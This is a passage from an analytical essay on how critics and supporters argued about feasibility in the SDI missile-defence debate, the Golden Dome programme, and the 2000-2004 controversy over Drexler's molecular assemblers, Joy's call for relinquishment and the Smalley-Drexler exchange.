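
The correction weakened the simplest objection to SDI, that it would be ruinously expensive even against the existing Soviet missiles. The two sides then argued about what would happen if the Soviet Union built more. Jastrow, citing physicists at Los Alamos, said that the number of satellites needed grew only as the square root of the number of missiles. By that rule, if the Soviet Union built 5,600 more missiles, for five times as many in total, a fleet of 100 satellites would need only about 120 more, compared with 400 more if the number grew in direct proportion.

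Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, replied that the true relationship was closer to direct proportion, because Soviet missiles stood in a band and were not scattered evenly over a huge area. The Union's authors made the same point with their opponents' figures. They started from a Livermore estimate of 120 lasers for 1,400 missiles grouped together. They then supposed that the Soviet Union added a cluster of 3,000 missiles that burned for only 40 seconds within the lasers' reach instead of 150:

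120 × (3,000 ÷ 1,400) × (150 ÷ 40) ≈ 964 extra lasers

At Jastrow's price, the United States would have to spend nearly $1 trillion to counter missiles estimated to cost about $50 billion. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison depends on a fast-burning missile that the Soviet Union had not built.

Jastrow noticed that all the physicists' errors made SDI look worse. He did not accuse them of lying, but suggested that theorists check a calculation less carefully when it gives the answer they expect. This plausibly explains how honest people make one-sided mistakes, and it applies equally to the programme's supporters. The physicists answered that they had also made large assumptions in SDI's favour, such as that its lasers would switch targets instantly and never miss.

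Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist who worked on SDI, wrote that SDI's critics "do not merit the political confidence of their fellow citizens". Edward Teller compared them to the opponents of the hydrogen bomb, who he said had argued that it "was not scientifically feasible" and would be too terrible if it were. Teller misdescribed the 1949 committee's position, but by 1985 he could cite the hydrogen bomb as something that eminent scientists had wrongly called impossible.

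Carter called the size of the fleet "a relatively insignificant issue". That was true of the engineering, but the number mattered in the public argument. Most readers couldn't judge a dispute about laser optics, but they could understand that famous physicists had published an estimate of 2,400 satellites and then changed it to 300.

### Software that nobody could test

The Union's panel had also warned that nobody could ever fully test SDI's software for the nuclear war in which it would have to work. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long advised the US Navy, based his whole case against SDI on this point. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the SDI organization on computing and explained his reasons in a series of short essays.

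Programmers would have to write software for weapons and sensors that nobody had yet designed, to counter an attack whose form they could not know in advance. All large programs contain errors, which engineers usually find and repair after the program is put to use. SDI's software would be used once, for minutes, with no chance to repair it. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software and that no foreseeable advance in programming would change this, though he did not claim to know that it would fail.

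Later that year, the panel Parnas had left concluded that a looser, decentralized design would make the software manageable, because engineers could test its parts separately. Such a design would probably be easier to build, but it would not answer Parnas's question about how the parts would behave together under attack.

In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Rebecca Slayton argues that physicists analysed idealized systems and drew their authority from their discipline's accepted mathematical rules, while computer experts analysed complex, faulty systems and appealed to common sense. In *Speaking as scientists*, she finds that the physicists reached some consensus by appealing to natural laws, but computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice.

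The satellite dispute shows a drawback of the physicists' approach. Opponents can check a number and use a mistake in it to discredit the physicists. Parnas gave his opponents no number to check, but he also had no calculation with which to force an optimistic programmer to agree with him.

### The physicists' study of 1987

In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, released a study of laser and particle-beam weapons. Its 17 authors, who had worked on it for 18 months, found "significant gaps" in scientific and engineering knowledge. They said it would take a decade or more of research to determine whether such weapons would be effective and survive an attack. They disputed that engineers could build the weapons soon, which was a milder claim than calling them "unattainable".

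The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, replied within days. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, called the study "basically good physics" within its scope, but objected that the panel had ignored kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it and which the administration hoped to deploy first. Some of SDI's supporters wanted to deploy something quickly for political reasons. Republican congressman Jack Kemp had complained that spending ten years studying feasibility "is not politically sustainable", according to Physics Today (1987).

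Holmes was right that a study of lasers could not rule out a shield without them. But Bethe and his colleagues had rejected kinetic weapons for the boost phase because they fly so slowly, compared with a beam of light, that the defence would need an uneconomically large number of them. A 1987 press report in another folder at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2025) describes a Livermore study that similarly found that the deployment planned for the 1990s would not be an effective shield and would need many more interceptors.

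A month later, Holmes (1987) went further in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* and called on the Society to withdraw the report. He cited Wood and the Los Alamos physicist Gregory Canavan, who had found errors of up to a factor of 100, all of which made the task look harder than it was. Jastrow had made much the same charge against the Union.

Physics Today, whose publisher counts the Society among its members, examined the errors in its June 1987 issue. The report's summary did give the shortfall in chemical lasers' power as a factor of 100, when the correct factor was about 20. The panel had originally used the right number for the lasers' power, but the SDI office changed it during a security review and later relented. The authors then corrected the chapter but forgot the summary. Another discrepancy, by a factor of 160, arose because Canavan had applied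 a passage about X-rays to a different kind of laser, though the authors admitted they should have labelled the passage more clearly.

Canavan himself rejected the accusation of bias. "There was no cabal," he told the magazine, and he blamed the panel's mathematics rather than its politics. The study's main finding still held after the correction, since lasers 20 times too weak were years from being useful. The Society's governing council was easier to criticize because it had issued a separate statement against early deployment, although the study had not examined the kinetic weapons that the administration wanted to deploy.

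### Why would it worry Moscow?

The opponents also argued, in the alternative, that trying to build the shield would make nuclear war more likely. The Union's panel wrote that these dangers would be "virtually independent" of how well the shield eventually performed, and that they would weigh heavily against the shield even if its technical prospects were much brighter.

An imperfect shield is most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American shield could stop 500 warheads and the Soviet Union had 9,000. If the Soviet Union launched them all, 8,500 would get through. But if the United States struck first and left only 600, the shield would stop all but 100. In a crisis, Soviet leaders who feared such a strike might decide to launch before they lost their missiles. The satellites would also be tempting targets, and lasers too weak to stop missiles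 could still destroy the satellites that each side used to detect an attack.

The physicists also expected an arms race, because military planners assume the worst. If American officials thought their shield was 50 per cent effective, Soviet planners might prepare for 90 per cent and build too many missiles, which would alarm the Americans in turn. The best evidence came from an earlier race, in which the United States developed missiles with several warheads largely in response to a rudimentary Soviet defence. It went on to deploy them even after the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had limited such defences, and the Soviet Union then did the same.

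Supporters replied that the two arguments contradicted each other. If cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield, Jastrow wrote, the Soviet Union would encourage the United States to waste its money. Instead it was "fighting tooth and nail" to stop the programme, so it evidently expected the shield to be hard to defeat.

Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, argued in The New York Review of Books in May 1987 that testing the weapons would do harm whether or not the shield worked. It would break the ABM Treaty and perhaps two others, and it could disrupt the satellites that the United States and the Soviet Union used to communicate and to monitor each other's forces. He also cited Robert McNamara, a former Secretary of Defense, who thought the Russians mainly feared that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

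Both points answer the charge of contradiction. A shield can fail to protect American cities and still weaken Soviet retaliation, because stopping 500 warheads would do little against an attack of 9,000 but would block most of a retaliatory strike of 600. A government's alarm also does not show that a technology works. Weinberger had called a similar Soviet system "one of the most frightening prospects" imaginable without proof that it would protect Soviet cities.

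The answer, however, concedes that a partial shield would do something. The Union's panel had already conceded that nobody could seriously object to a perfect shield that appeared overnight. So the second argument still depended on performance, since it required a long period in which the shield was neither perfect nor useless. Supporters could then argue about that period. *SDI Is Not for Don Quixote*, in the Los Angeles Times, asked why Soviet leaders would start a nuclear war merely because striking first was less disastrous than striking second. The critics' best reply was that the comparison would matter to leaders who already believed war was unavoidable.

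Publicizing the cheap countermeasures was also in some tension with predicting a Soviet panic. Soviet scientists could read about them in *Scientific American*, and Zuckerman noted that the physicist Andrei Sakharov agreed that countermeasures would be easier and cheaper than a space defence. Bethe and his colleagues thought the cheapest and surest response would be to build more missiles, real and fake, which would still mean an arms race. But in February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped insisting that a treaty on medium-range missiles wait for limits on SDI, although the American programme continued. Soviet opposition was evidently less rigid than some predictions had implied.

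### Nitze's two conditions

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, proposed a way for the administration to support research before settling whether the shield would work. Time reported that he set two conditions for deployment. The defences had to be "survivable", meaning able to withstand an attack, because otherwise they would tempt an enemy to strike first. They also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences had to cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them. If the technology could not meet these standards, Nitze said, "we are not about to deploy them".

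These conditions turned two of the critics' objections into tests the programme had to pass. They also connected the technical argument to the argument about stability, because a shield that failed either test would encourage a first strike or an arms race. Congress wrote similar conditions into law later that year.

By the critics' figures, the shield was far from passing the cost test. In their example of 3,000 new missiles, the defence cost about 20 times as much as the offence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Controversy over 'Star Wars', CON* (August 1985) put the attacker's advantage at five or ten to one, even for a defence that saved only half the buildings in major cities.

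Such a condition binds a government only if somebody will say that the technology does not meet it. General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, rejected predictions of failure because his critics had not demonstrated it. Zuckerman pointed out that this reasoning would let research continue for ever. Nitze held to his conditions. When Weinberger wanted a commitment to deploy in March 1987, Nitze wrote that nobody could yet say that any prospective defence would survive an attack.

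### What became of the programme

SDI never produced a shield. President George H. W. Bush reduced its aim in 1991 to stopping limited attacks, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organization and turned mainly to defences against shorter-range missiles. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later installed a few dozen ground-based interceptors, intended to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Handley (2023), in *Reagan's 'Star Wars' at 40*, attributes the meagre results largely to a plan that was far too ambitious for the technology of its time.

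This suggests that the critics were right about total defence, but it doesn't show that they stopped it. The clearest change during the debate was in the programme's stated purpose. Bethe and his colleagues reported in October 1984 that officials, facing mounting criticism, were offering less ambitious reasons for the programme, such as strengthening deterrence. The pro-SDI writer in the Los Angeles Times also noted in 1986 that the debate had moved from a perfect defence to tasks that even many critics thought achievable, such as protecting military bases. The narrower purpose was easier to defend, and the critics' strongest argument, which was against total defence, largely didn't apply to it.

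The technical critique's effect on funding is harder to establish, because nothing in this record separates it from other causes. When Physics Today reported on the Society's study in June 1987, both houses of Congress already wanted to cut at least $2 billion from the administration's request. The study may have helped them, but legislators also had a large budget deficit to consider, and spending on SDI continued to grow for much of the 1980s. By the time Bush and Clinton scaled the programme back, the Soviet threat that had justified it was disappearing.

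### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile shield, soon named Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and stop close to 100 per cent of incoming missiles.

The American Physical Society had published another study early that year. This one considered only a small attack by North Korea, and it did examine interceptors that collide with their targets. It estimated that a defence would need about 16,000 such interceptors in orbit to counter ten solid-fuelled missiles launched in quick succession.

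In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office made its own estimate of nearly $1.2 trillion for the whole system over 20 years. It assumed a fleet of 7,800 orbiting interceptors that could engage only ten missiles at a time, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) put the interceptors' share at about $730 billion, or about $73 billion for each missile they could engage at once. Nitze's second condition requires comparing such costs with what an attacker would pay for an eleventh missile.

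People again disputed the count. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the budget office had made assumptions about the number and type of interceptors the project would need. According to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), the general in charge of Golden Dome told Congress that outside analysts simply multiplied the cost of older systems. The new estimates of 7,800 and 16,000 differ by a factor of about two, far less than the spread from 90 to 2,400 in 1984. The new estimates are also much larger for each missile stopped, because a laser can fire repeatedly but an interceptor destroys at most one target.

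The official aims have also narrowed, and faster than they did in the 1980s. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the first phase focused on deterring a strike against American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state. The programme's leader has conceded that orbiting interceptors may be too expensive to build, which comes close to accepting a condition like Nitze's.

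Opponents now rely more on cost than on the claim that the technology is unattainable, but the cost argument could weaken if companies build and launch interceptors much more cheaply. Lower prices would not weaken an argument about how a rival would react in the same way. The budget office concluded that its notional shield could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the office called the strategic consequences unclear because they depended on "an adversary's perception of the defense's capability" and on how that adversary responded.

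## Molecular nanotechnology, 2000 to 2004

People who wanted to stop molecular nanotechnology said that it was coming, while many who wanted research to continue said that it was impossible. Opponents of missile defence, by contrast, argued that it would not work.

The debate was about Drexler's assemblers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003) explains how these would work. A simple computer directs a molecular arm, whose tip carries a reactive molecular fragment to a chosen spot and bonds it there. One arm would need millions of years to make a useful amount of anything, so a factory would need trillions of them. Early designs had assemblers build more assemblers to reach that number. If every assembler made one copy of itself an hour, a single one would become a trillion in 40 hours.

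Drexler warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that replicators tougher than bacteria might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo problem". To cause it, escaped machines would have to find fuel and raw materials in the wild as well as copy themselves. Designers therefore proposed feeding assemblers special materials and sending their instructions from a central computer, which could be switched off to stop the copying. Kurzweil granted that more sophisticated replicators might be able to live off the natural world and would then be a grave threat.

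### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy had stopped worrying about nanotechnology once before, when he came to doubt that it would work. In 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not ignore the ethics of what they were doing. Physicists then convinced him that the technology might never work, or at least not soon, and he turned to the software that became Java. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from individual molecules was now practical. Joy, who now expected the dangers described in *Engines of Creation* to become real, reread the book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its warnings.

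Joy's essay, which *Wired* published in April 2000, relied heavily on other people's forecasts. He took his account of what assemblers could do from Drexler, and the idea that intelligent machines might replace humanity from Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Joy added that computers would probably be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000, which he thought was enough to make such intelligent machines possible. He considered the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years".

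The step from molecular electronics to assemblers was the weakest part of this forecast. A molecule that works as a switch in a circuit does not pick up other molecules and put them in place. Joy linked the two because he expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within the decade and to draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology.

Joy thought these technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb explodes only once, but a replicator could make more of itself. Building a bomb also takes rare materials and closely guarded information, while he believed that small groups or even individuals could produce a replicator with knowledge alone.

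Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would protect the biosphere as an immune system protects a body. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, and he cited the Strategic Defense Initiative as an earlier shield that experts had thought nonsense. He called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative". He took encouragement from the American decision to give up biological weapons, a policy that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended to other countries. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept a vast programme, so the precedent also shows how a ban can fail.

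Joy admitted that relinquishment would be burdensome to enforce. Companies were developing these technologies for sale, so inspectors would have to inspect private laboratories and computer networks on "an unprecedented scale", with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would have to swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it. Because these heavy burdens would apply whether or not assemblers worked, his case required either a fairly high probability that they would work or enormous harm if they did, and he argued that both conditions were met.

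He also thought the breakthrough to self-replication might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had, whereas the last step to the atomic bomb was large and hard. This gave him a reason not to wait for proof, since a government that waited for a working replicator might have no time left to act.

After more than 20 years of trying to make computers reliable, he wrote that people "tend to overestimate our design abilities" and concluded that powerful new machines would probably go wrong. A sceptic could conclude from the same experience that engineers would never get an assembler to work at all.

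### McKibben assumes success

In April 2003 the environmental writer Bill McKibben published *Enough*, which argues that people should stop short of some uses of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology. A month later he set out the argument about nanotechnology in an *Ecologist* article, *More Than Enough*. It asks readers to "assume for a moment" that the technology works just as its proponents hope and that the safeguards work too.

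This assumption set aside gray goo. McKibben objected to what would happen if the technology worked. If a machine could turn dirt into steak at the touch of a button, nobody would need to work to survive, and he believed that "human meaning is produced by human effort". He gave the example of a neighbour who grew organic potatoes and spent all year working out when to plant, water and pick them. The neighbour was not rich but seemed deeply happy.

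Joy's catastrophe required an accident or a malicious act, whereas McKibben thought that ordinary use would lead to the loss of meaning. Better safety engineering could therefore weaken Joy's case without affecting McKibben's. But McKibben's concern about potato growers still depended on whether anyone could build an assembler.

In *Enough*, McKibben gave reasons for taking the forecasts seriously. *Germline Warfare*, a sympathetic review in The Nation, says he built on the research and visions of the technologists, many of whom worked at the world's most prestigious universities. Their ambitions are a good reason to ask whether the public shares them, but only weak evidence that the technologists will succeed.

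McKibben also argued from the pace of change. The Texas Observer's *The End of Genetic Innocence* reports that he relied heavily on "the knee of the curve", the point at which steady growth suddenly becomes too fast for people to manage. An exponential curve has no such point, because it rises by the same percentage in every period, and the apparent bend in a graph moves when the scale changes. McKibben could have pointed to a particular threshold, such as the first working assembler, but no one can predict from a general growth rate when engineers will cross it.

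Kurzweil estimated that the smallest features of manufactured devices were shrinking by a factor of four per decade, and that electronics had recently passed below 100 nanometres. Atoms in a solid sit roughly 0.2 nanometres apart, which is 500 times smaller. At that rate, the trend alone would have taken about 45 years to reach atomic precision, arriving in the late 2040s. Kurzweil's forecast of molecular assembly by the 2020s therefore depended on chemists achieving it by another route.

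McKibben's best reason for acting early was that the new technologies "don't yet exist". According to the Texas Observer, he thought this made his generation better placed to restrain technology than earlier societies had been. The argument did not depend on when the technologies would arrive. Nobody's job or profits depended on assemblers in 2003, so a ban then would have faced less resistance than a ban on a product already in use.

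McKibben's concession did shift some of the argument to his question about what people need. Richard Jones, a British physicist who was sceptical of Drexler's designs, reviewed the book on his blog, Soft Machines. *Not Enough (Yet)* accepts much of what McKibben says about being human and does not discuss feasibility, but it objects that people do not yet have enough technology. Citing the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, Jones wrote that farming without artificial fertilizer could feed only 40 per cent of the world's population on current diets, or half of it on a frugal one.

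Other readers came to believe in the technology more firmly than the evidence supported. The novelist Margaret Atwood, reviewing *Enough* in The New York Review of Books, described nanotechnology as "well on the way" and gray goo as "a real fear". Her evidence was a report of a device that assembled water from hydrogen and oxygen in the air, although air contains almost no free hydrogen. In *Manipulating mankind*, written for a Vermont newspaper, Bazilchuk (2003) wrote that some of the book's imaginings were bound to be wrong, "but that's not the point". However, which of them are wrong matters a good deal for deciding which technology to restrict first.

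### Replies that attacked the premise

George Gilder, a technology writer, and his colleague Richard Vigilante gave Joy the bluntest answer: "there are, to date, no nanobots". This was true, and McKibben later treated the same fact as a reason to act. The absence of nanobots is not by itself evidence about whether they can be built, but it does show how much of Joy's case rested on forecasts, since he could not point to even a crude replicator that had caused trouble.

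*McKibben misses opportunity by focusing on nonexistent 'bots'* (2004), in the trade publication Semiconductor Digest, accuses McKibben of keeping scientific doubts from his readers, who "will never know" that many researchers doubted or dismissed assemblers. It notes that his book treats genetics more carefully, distinguishing treatments that affect one patient from changes that pass to later generations. The book apparently made inheritable genetic changes and assemblers seem equally inevitable, although scientists had already made such changes in animals and assemblers existed only in the imagination.

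The reviewer also objected to McKibben's choice of source. *Enough* quotes an unnamed "nanotech enthusiast" who planned to replace the circulation of the blood with tiny robot tankers. The enthusiast was Chris Phoenix, a software developer. The reviewer thought McKibben had presented him as typical of the field and left out the researchers working on real nanoscale medicines.

This criticism applies only partly to McKibben's *Ecologist* article, which labels its premise as an assumption. But the article does not mention that prominent chemists rejected the premise, so readers who rely on it cannot tell whether most experts would give the premise a 90 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of being true.

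Brown and Duguid (2000) replied more carefully in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Both men worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Drexler and his collaborator Ralph Merkle had used computers to design and simulate molecular devices. Brown and Duguid thought the simulations showed "definitively" that such devices were feasible in theory. But nobody had laid out a detailed route from simulation to a practical system, and they expected useful systems to be decades away. They therefore conceded that the devices were physically possible but disputed that they could be engineered within Joy's 20 years.

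They wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the later steps as trivial once somebody has taken the first. They argued that Joy had taken enormous steps of this kind, from a short protein fragment that could copy itself to the prospect of uncontrollable replication, and from simulated parts to runaway nanotechnology.

Brown and Duguid also argued that Joy had ignored society's influence on technology. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours of failed power stations greatly slowed the nuclear industry. Opposition to genetically modified food had recently slowed companies that had seemed unstoppable a year before.

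This part of their reply is less opposed to Joy than it seems. The campaigners who slowed nuclear power acted because they were alarmed, and Joy was trying to raise an alarm. Brown and Duguid acknowledged this, writing that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted and that Joy might do the same. Their examples give some reason to hope that society will respond to warnings, but no reason to stop giving them.

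They applied the same reasoning to Joy's fears about robots, writing in 2000 that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language and common sense of a five-year-old. That judgment has held up poorly, since machines now hold fluent conversations, write software and prove theorems. Within a generation, researchers found a way to build machines that talk, but they have not found a way to build assemblers. Readers in 2000 could not have worked out which technology would arrive first from the fact that nobody could describe a route to either.

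### Kurzweil's advice to his own side

Kurzweil opposed relinquishment as firmly as Gilder and Vigilante did, but he told them that disputing feasibility was "not the best strategy". He explained the reasoning behind such advice in his December 2003 essay.

Kurzweil thought that sceptics had an unfair but temporary advantage, because nobody can produce a future technology to prove them wrong. Before the first aeroplane flew, sceptics could ask why nobody had demonstrated powered flight if it was feasible. In 1990 the chess champion Garry Kasparov scoffed at the idea that a computer could beat him, and in 1997 one did. Kurzweil concluded that denying the feasibility of an approaching technology was "a short-sighted strategy".

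Reassuring the public that assemblers were impossible also did harm before the technology arrived. It meant denying their benefits as well as their dangers, and researchers who believed the denial would neither pursue the benefits nor work on safeguards.

He recommended defending the technology on its merits. Computer networks had led to software viruses, but engineers had developed defences, and few people would give up the internet to be rid of viruses. Joy had already identified a weakness in this comparison. A computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network, whereas a runaway replicator would cause physical damage and might leave nobody alive to improve the defences.

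Kurzweil's advice was sound if assemblers were going to be built, but of little use to an opponent who sincerely believed they were not. He also had a stake in the matter, since his forecasts for the 2020s depended on molecular assembly.

### The quarrel over fingers

Smalley sincerely believed that molecular assemblers were not possible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he asked how soon the world would see Drexler's robots and answered "never". His two objections were both about the "fingers" an assembler would use to handle atoms.

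In a typical chemical reaction, five to fifteen atoms shift position together. Smalley argued that an assembler would need a finger to control each atom, and that the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would not all fit around the reaction. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the finger holding it and fail to release.

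Drexler replied in his open letter of April 2003 that nobody had proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place. The molecule's atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, so the assembler would not need to handle each one separately. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins, already make precise structures without fingers.

In the letters that Baum introduced that December, Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes and used it to raise a new objection. Enzymes work in water, he said, and cannot make anything that water would destroy. Living things can build wood, flesh and bone, but not steel or a silicon crystal. An assembler that worked like an enzyme would share these limits, and one that worked without water would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

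Drexler answered that his model was a factory, in which computers would control conveyors and positioning devices that brought molecules together in a near vacuum. Chemists ordinarily mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions, many of which produce something unwanted. A machine that controlled where each molecule went could prevent most unwanted encounters and repeatedly press the right molecules together in the best alignment. Drexler calculated that it could perform about a million such steps a second with the reliability of a computer.

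Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually produce a reaction, but not usually the one the designer wanted. He argued that the atoms have to move along a particular path, and that steering them takes something very like an enzyme. He thought the list of reactions an arm could perform reliably would be "a very, very short list". He also claimed that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler had in effect admitted that the idea could not work.

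Smalley had not shown that assemblers would break a law of nature. His objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's designs, which had none, and Kurzweil pointed out that Smalley was also wrong about water, since some enzymes work in organic solvents and a few with no liquid at all. But Drexler had not shown that anyone could build an assembler, or that a mechanical arm could make a useful range of products. Finding out how many reactions would work required experiments, and almost nobody had done them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a reference book sympathetic to the programme, says that Drexler's main technical work made a persuasive case for assemblers but gave "no design for a specific assembler".

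Smalley then wrote in his last letter that he had recently spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston, who had been asked to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks". He read the best 30 essays. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The children's fear had no bearing on whether assemblers would work. Thirty selected essays are a small sample, but they suggest that the warnings had reached children who had heard little of the scientific doubt.

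Drexler's position was awkward for anyone who wanted a ban, because he agreed with Joy about the danger but concluded that the United States should develop molecular manufacturing faster. The technology would be so powerful, he wrote, that failing to develop it would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". Joy had feared such an arms race, but by conceding that assemblers were both feasible and powerful, he had accepted the two premises of the case for racing.

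### How the predictions turned out

Drexler had warned that false denials would inevitably fail and expose scientists to a "destructive backlash". But in American funding policy, the denial succeeded almost at once. In late 2003, Congress passed a law that put federal spending on nanotechnology on course to exceed $1 billion a year. The New Atlantis reports that an earlier version of the bill required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Late in the process, legislators changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine placing them. Chemists had already achieved this, so studying its feasibility could not show whether Drexler's proposal was feasible.

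An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president publicly mocked those who complained as people living in "their mom's basements". Yet the New Atlantis argued that legislators were paying for Drexler's vision, since stain-resistant trousers hardly justified billions of dollars. One congressman had spoken of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The industry benefited from the hopes Drexler had raised while disowning the dangers that came with them.

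The National Research Council considered Drexler's proposal anyway in its required review in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and it recommended experiments. Brown and Duguid had said something similar in 2000.

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology in July 2004, after Prince Charles had voiced concern about it. They found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible, and turned to the extremely small particles that companies were already making. They recommended that regulators treat a chemical in that form as a new substance, because it may be more toxic than the same chemical in larger pieces. Though sceptical about assemblers, the two academies thus proposed more practical regulation than Joy had.

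Drexler still disputed the technical criticism. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that he thought the objections of Jones, Smalley and the Royal Society were based on misunderstandings, and that he no longer had in mind a universal assembler that could make any possible object.

| Who | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within 20 years | The 20 years ended without one |
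| Brown and Duguid, 2000 | Useful systems probably decades away | Correct so far |
| Smalley, 2001 | Never | Not refuted, but nobody has proved it |
| Drexler, 2003 | Denial will fail and cause a backlash | Denial prevailed in policy, with no large backlash |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | Molecular assembly by the 2020s, and denial will backfire | No assembler yet, with three years of the decade left |

Nobody is known to have built an assembler or a factory of the kind Drexler described, though some research has moved in that direction. *Molecular assembler*, an encyclopedia entry, records that a British research council provided about £1.5 million for such research in 2008. It also describes a later molecular machine whose arm moves a molecule between sites where different reactions occur. An article published alongside that work called the machine a molecular assembler, but the machine makes small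 molecules in solution and cannot copy itself.

Drexler and Kurzweil were predicting what would happen to a false denial, and no working machine has yet shown the denials to be false. Their warnings may still come true if somebody builds an assembler. But both men wrote as though this would happen soon enough to harm the people then issuing denials. When Smalley died in 2005, no working machine had contradicted him.

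Denying that molecular manufacturing was feasible may have slowed its development, which was part of what Joy wanted. Drexler complained in 2003 that the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility was holding back American progress. If he was right, Smalley and the industry slowed molecular manufacturing more than Joy's call for relinquishment did, although they did not want to restrict nanotechnology. The technical problems alone may have been hard enough to slow it as much.

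### The price of conceding

Governments did not adopt Joy's proposal, so nobody gave up useful research because of his forecast. His concession was costly in other ways.

It left him dependent on a scenario that its inventor, Drexler, soon revised. In his reply to Smalley, Drexler wrote that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 2004 he published a paper with Phoenix, whose plans for the bloodstream McKibben had quoted. They argued that manufacturers did not need machines that could replicate on their own. A desktop-sized factory could build the parts of another factory using machinery that was fixed in place and could not feed on natural materials. Phoenix explains in Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop* that production could still grow exponentially, because each set of tools would build another. Somebody would then have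 to design gray goo deliberately, which would be very difficult and bring little gain. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about new weapons and an arms race.

Joy had also worried about military uses, but his case centred on self-replication. An advocate who borrows a forecast from a technology's promoters also has to follow their revisions, or may end up campaigning against a design they have abandoned.

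The focus on assemblers also left less room for discussion of products people could already buy. The 2004 review of *Enough* criticized McKibben for neglecting carbon molecules and nanofibres, which might save lives or threaten them, and which researchers "actually can" examine. Public alarm about gray goo may have helped persuade Congress to fund studies of nanotechnology's health and social effects in the same 2003 law. If so, fear of an unlikely danger drew attention to more ordinary ones, though nothing in this record shows how much it contributed.

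A missed date also harms an advocate's credibility. One failed forecast is weak evidence of bad judgement, since an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen 30 per cent of the time. But Joy gave no probability beyond "quite likely", so nobody can tell how wrong he was, and opponents of the next warning can cite his missed date. McKibben's premise carried less of this risk because he asked readers to assume success without predicting it. The philosopher Nordmann also objected to this kind of reasoning, because people tend to start treating the assumption as fact as the argument proceeds.

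Some restrictions would have been worth having even without a confident forecast. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, published guidelines against unrestricted self-replication, especially in the natural environment. Phoenix and Drexler proposed a ban on building anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine. Manufacturers had no use for such a machine if fixed factories could do the same work, so a narrow ban would have hardly affected them. It would also have needed far fewer inspectors than Joy's plan to police whole fields of research.

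## Whether granting feasibility feeds hype

Joy and McKibben took their forecasts of nanotechnology from its promoters and turned them into warnings. Nordmann thought that debates built on such forecasts were flawed from the start, whichever side people took. His 2007 paper is mainly about human enhancement, such as the brain implants and greatly extended lives that enthusiasts expected from nanotechnology. But his argument applies to anyone who grants that a technology is coming in order to warn against it.

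He objected to a pattern he called "if and then", in which a writer suggests that a technology is possible, then treats it as inevitable by naming a consequence that demands attention now. One of his examples is the claim that if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance.

His clearest example concerns research on ageing, and it has three steps:

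1. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder.
2. Biomedical research might one day stop ageing.
3. Anyone who questions that research is therefore complicit in murder.

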